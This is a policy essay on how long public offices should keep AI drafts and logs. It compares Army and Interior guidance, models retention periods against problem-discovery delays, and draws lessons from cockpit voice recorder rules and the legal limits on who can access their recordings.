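The U.S. Army memo *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (August 2025) comes close to the first rule. It tells the owners of the Army's AI systems to capture every part of an exchange, including inputs, outputs, iterations and feedback.

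The memo is inconsistent about which user interactions to keep. One paragraph directs system owners to retain all of them, including prompts, "as official records". The next directs them to identify which parts qualify as records, check those against retention schedules and document their reasons. There would be no need to identify records if everything qualified. The news article *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) reported the first instruction but not the second, so its readers could think the Army keeps everything.

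The Army's approach is best read as capturing everything first and sorting it afterwards. If the caseworker worked for the Army, its system would save both drafts of the refusal letter, and system owners and records staff would then decide whether to keep them. This is better than relying on a busy caseworker to save the right draft. It also fits NARA's later memorandum, under which a stored log of AI use is not automatically a record.

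The Army's approach has drawbacks, though. Each system needs tools to flag, store and retrieve prompts, and somebody has to do the sorting. Under the memo, staff must also minimise data collection, which is hard to reconcile with capturing every iteration. The memo sets no retention period of its own.

The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed in February 2026, is much looser. It describes keeping records of AI use in official duties as a "best practice", but doesn't specifically mention drafts or set a retention period. It also recommends making those records accessible to the public, which is likely to worry officials who want to ask a chatbot candid questions.

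The department asks staff to cite the tool, month and year in official content that AI generated or significantly influenced. Adding this citation takes almost no effort. An applicant who saw it on the benefits letter would learn that the office had used a model and might ask for the drafts, but the citation wouldn't help if the office had already deleted them.

### Setting the period

If an office keeps all its drafts for a fixed time, it can use them to document any problem that surfaces within that time, but none that surfaces later.

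Suppose problems take nine months to surface on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining problems surfaces each month. The share that surfaces within *t* months is then:

1 − e^(−t/9)

| Retention period | Problems still documented when they surface | Size of archive, compared with six months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11% | One-sixth |
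| 6 months | 49% | Same |
| 1 year | 74% | Twice |
| 2 years | 93% | Four times |
| 6 years | Over 99.9% | Twelve times |

Under these assumptions, keeping records for only six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for logs, would lose the evidence for half of all problems. Extending the period to two years would make the archive four times as large and nearly double the share of problems with surviving evidence. Extending it from two years to six would triple the archive's size but add only about seven percentage points to that share.

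Under the sixth rule, staff must also stop the deletion in time. If they did this for four out of five problems that surfaced within six months, the office would preserve the evidence for only 39% of all problems (0.49 × 0.8).

The nine-month average is an assumption, and real figures are scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that reports of AI incidents can lag the events by days to months. Often nobody can calculate the delay. In the data for *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, only 4,276 of 9,001 incidents had a recorded start date for the harm.

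Incident databases probably also make delays look shorter than they are. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, an incident can reach a public database only if somebody records the harm and the record survives. If organisations delete their logs after 30 days, problems that surface later are less likely to be counted.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days after approval. These figures suggest that a fault in a whole product can take more than a year to come to light, though they don't measure the delay between an error and its discovery, because a device may work well for a year before it fails. An office that wanted to trace such a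 fault back to a model's first letters would need drafts from more than a year earlier.

An office could estimate the delay from its own complaints, but it would have to follow each letter long enough to catch late complaints, so it would do better to start with letters sent several years ago. If the true average delay were nine months and the office followed each letter for only a year, the complaints it saw would have an average delay of about 4.7 months. Using that figure in the formula, the office would conclude that one year of retention covers 92% of problems, when the real share is 74%.

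Appeals may need a separate calculation, because a legal deadline cuts off the long delays in the exponential model. If applicants had 90 days to appeal, the office could cover nearly all appeals by keeping drafts for 90 days plus the time it takes to register an appeal and stop the deletion. Lawsuits and faults in the AI model could still surface much later. For attacks on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues say it is still unclear how much activity before and after an incident organisations need to log.

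### Cockpit voice recorders

A longer retention period is easier to accept if few people can read the material. Aviation has decades of experience with recordings that investigators need but the people recorded would rather keep private.

A cockpit voice recorder captures pilots' conversations, radio messages and sounds such as alarms. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest audio. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and until recently US rules required two hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

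The change followed a near-disaster in San Francisco in July 2017. An Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, and descended below 100 feet before it began to climb. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, identified 33 other events in which recordings were overwritten. In each case, the crew took too long to recognise that the event was serious, or the aircraft kept flying for more than two hours afterwards. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2024) listed 14 more investigations hampered by overwritten recordings since 2018.

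One of the 14 concerned the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in January 2024. In response, the FAA advised airlines to cut power to the recorder straight after a reportable event and to put the procedure in their manuals (Godlewski, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, 2026). The advice is voluntary (FAA, *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)*, 2026). The flight's recording was lost even though everyone on board knew that something had gone badly wrong. A benefits office that relies on staff to stop a deletion timer should expect some failures too, since its errors are much less obvious.

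The FAA's estimates also suggest that it is cheaper to build in longer retention from the start than to add it later. A 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders on 23,273 existing aircraft at $25,000 each would cost about $582 million, before any extra installation work. The NTSB wanted replacements only on aircraft that must also carry a flight data recorder. It estimated that there were about 13,500 of these, and replacing their recorders at the same price would cost about $338 million. The FAA left replacements out of its rule, but Congress has required them on many airliners by 2030.

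### Who can hear the recordings

US law limits what each body can do with a recording:

- The FAA may not use it to fine pilots or take action against their licences.
- The NTSB may not publish the audio, but the U.S. Code's *49 USC 1114* requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.
- In a lawsuit, a judge must first review the unpublished material in private. Under the U.S. Code, a party can get more of the transcript only if it needs it for a fair trial, and can get the audio only if the transcript isn't enough. The judge must restrict the material to that case, and seal any of it that becomes evidence.

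A city could copy parts of this system. An auditor could read every draft but publish only error rates and the few passages needed to explain them, and the city could promise not to use the archive to discipline caseworkers. A legislature would have to create the limits on court use, because a city's internal policy doesn't bind a judge.

Pilots still objected to the longer recordings. Of the 114 submissions the FAA received, 37 raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions and individual commenters feared leaks, disciplinary action and prosecution. Some warned that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents. Others said a 25-hour recording would expose earlier flights unrelated to the incident. The FAA replied that its restrictions apply to recordings of any length and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It decided that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy concerns,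 but in its reply it cited no measurements of whether longer recordings make crews speak less freely.

The unions' best argument is that the law makes the NTSB protect the recordings but doesn't stop airlines from disclosing them, as the president of the largest pilots' union pointed out in FLYING Magazine's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*. The FAA conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording after getting it back. AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule* reports that unions were also worried about police use. The gap in protection from employers would be wider in an office, where the employer holds the archive from the start.

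The EU's rules on reporting aviation incidents partly address that worry. They make reporting mandatory, but they also protect the person reporting from punishment and require identifying details to be removed. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for serious AI incidents.

### Why an office is not a cockpit

Keeping twenty-five hours of cockpit recording is enough for most flights because people usually notice a dangerous landing within a day. A family wrongly refused rent support may not find out for months, if ever, so a benefits office would have to keep its AI drafts far longer. The drafts are also more sensitive, because they describe the health, income and children of people who never agreed to appear in them, while a cockpit recording mainly captures professionals at work.

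A cockpit recorder is also hard to avoid, because pilots can only fly the aircraft from the cockpit it records. A caseworker who dislikes the archive can get around it by using a private ChatGPT account on a phone.

The restrictions on court use would be the riskiest part to copy. Aviation can withhold recordings from most litigants partly because the NTSB investigates independently and publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. Most benefits offices have no equivalent investigator. If a legislature sealed the drafts without creating one, an applicant could lose access to evidence that the office had used the wrong limit, and nobody else might look for it.
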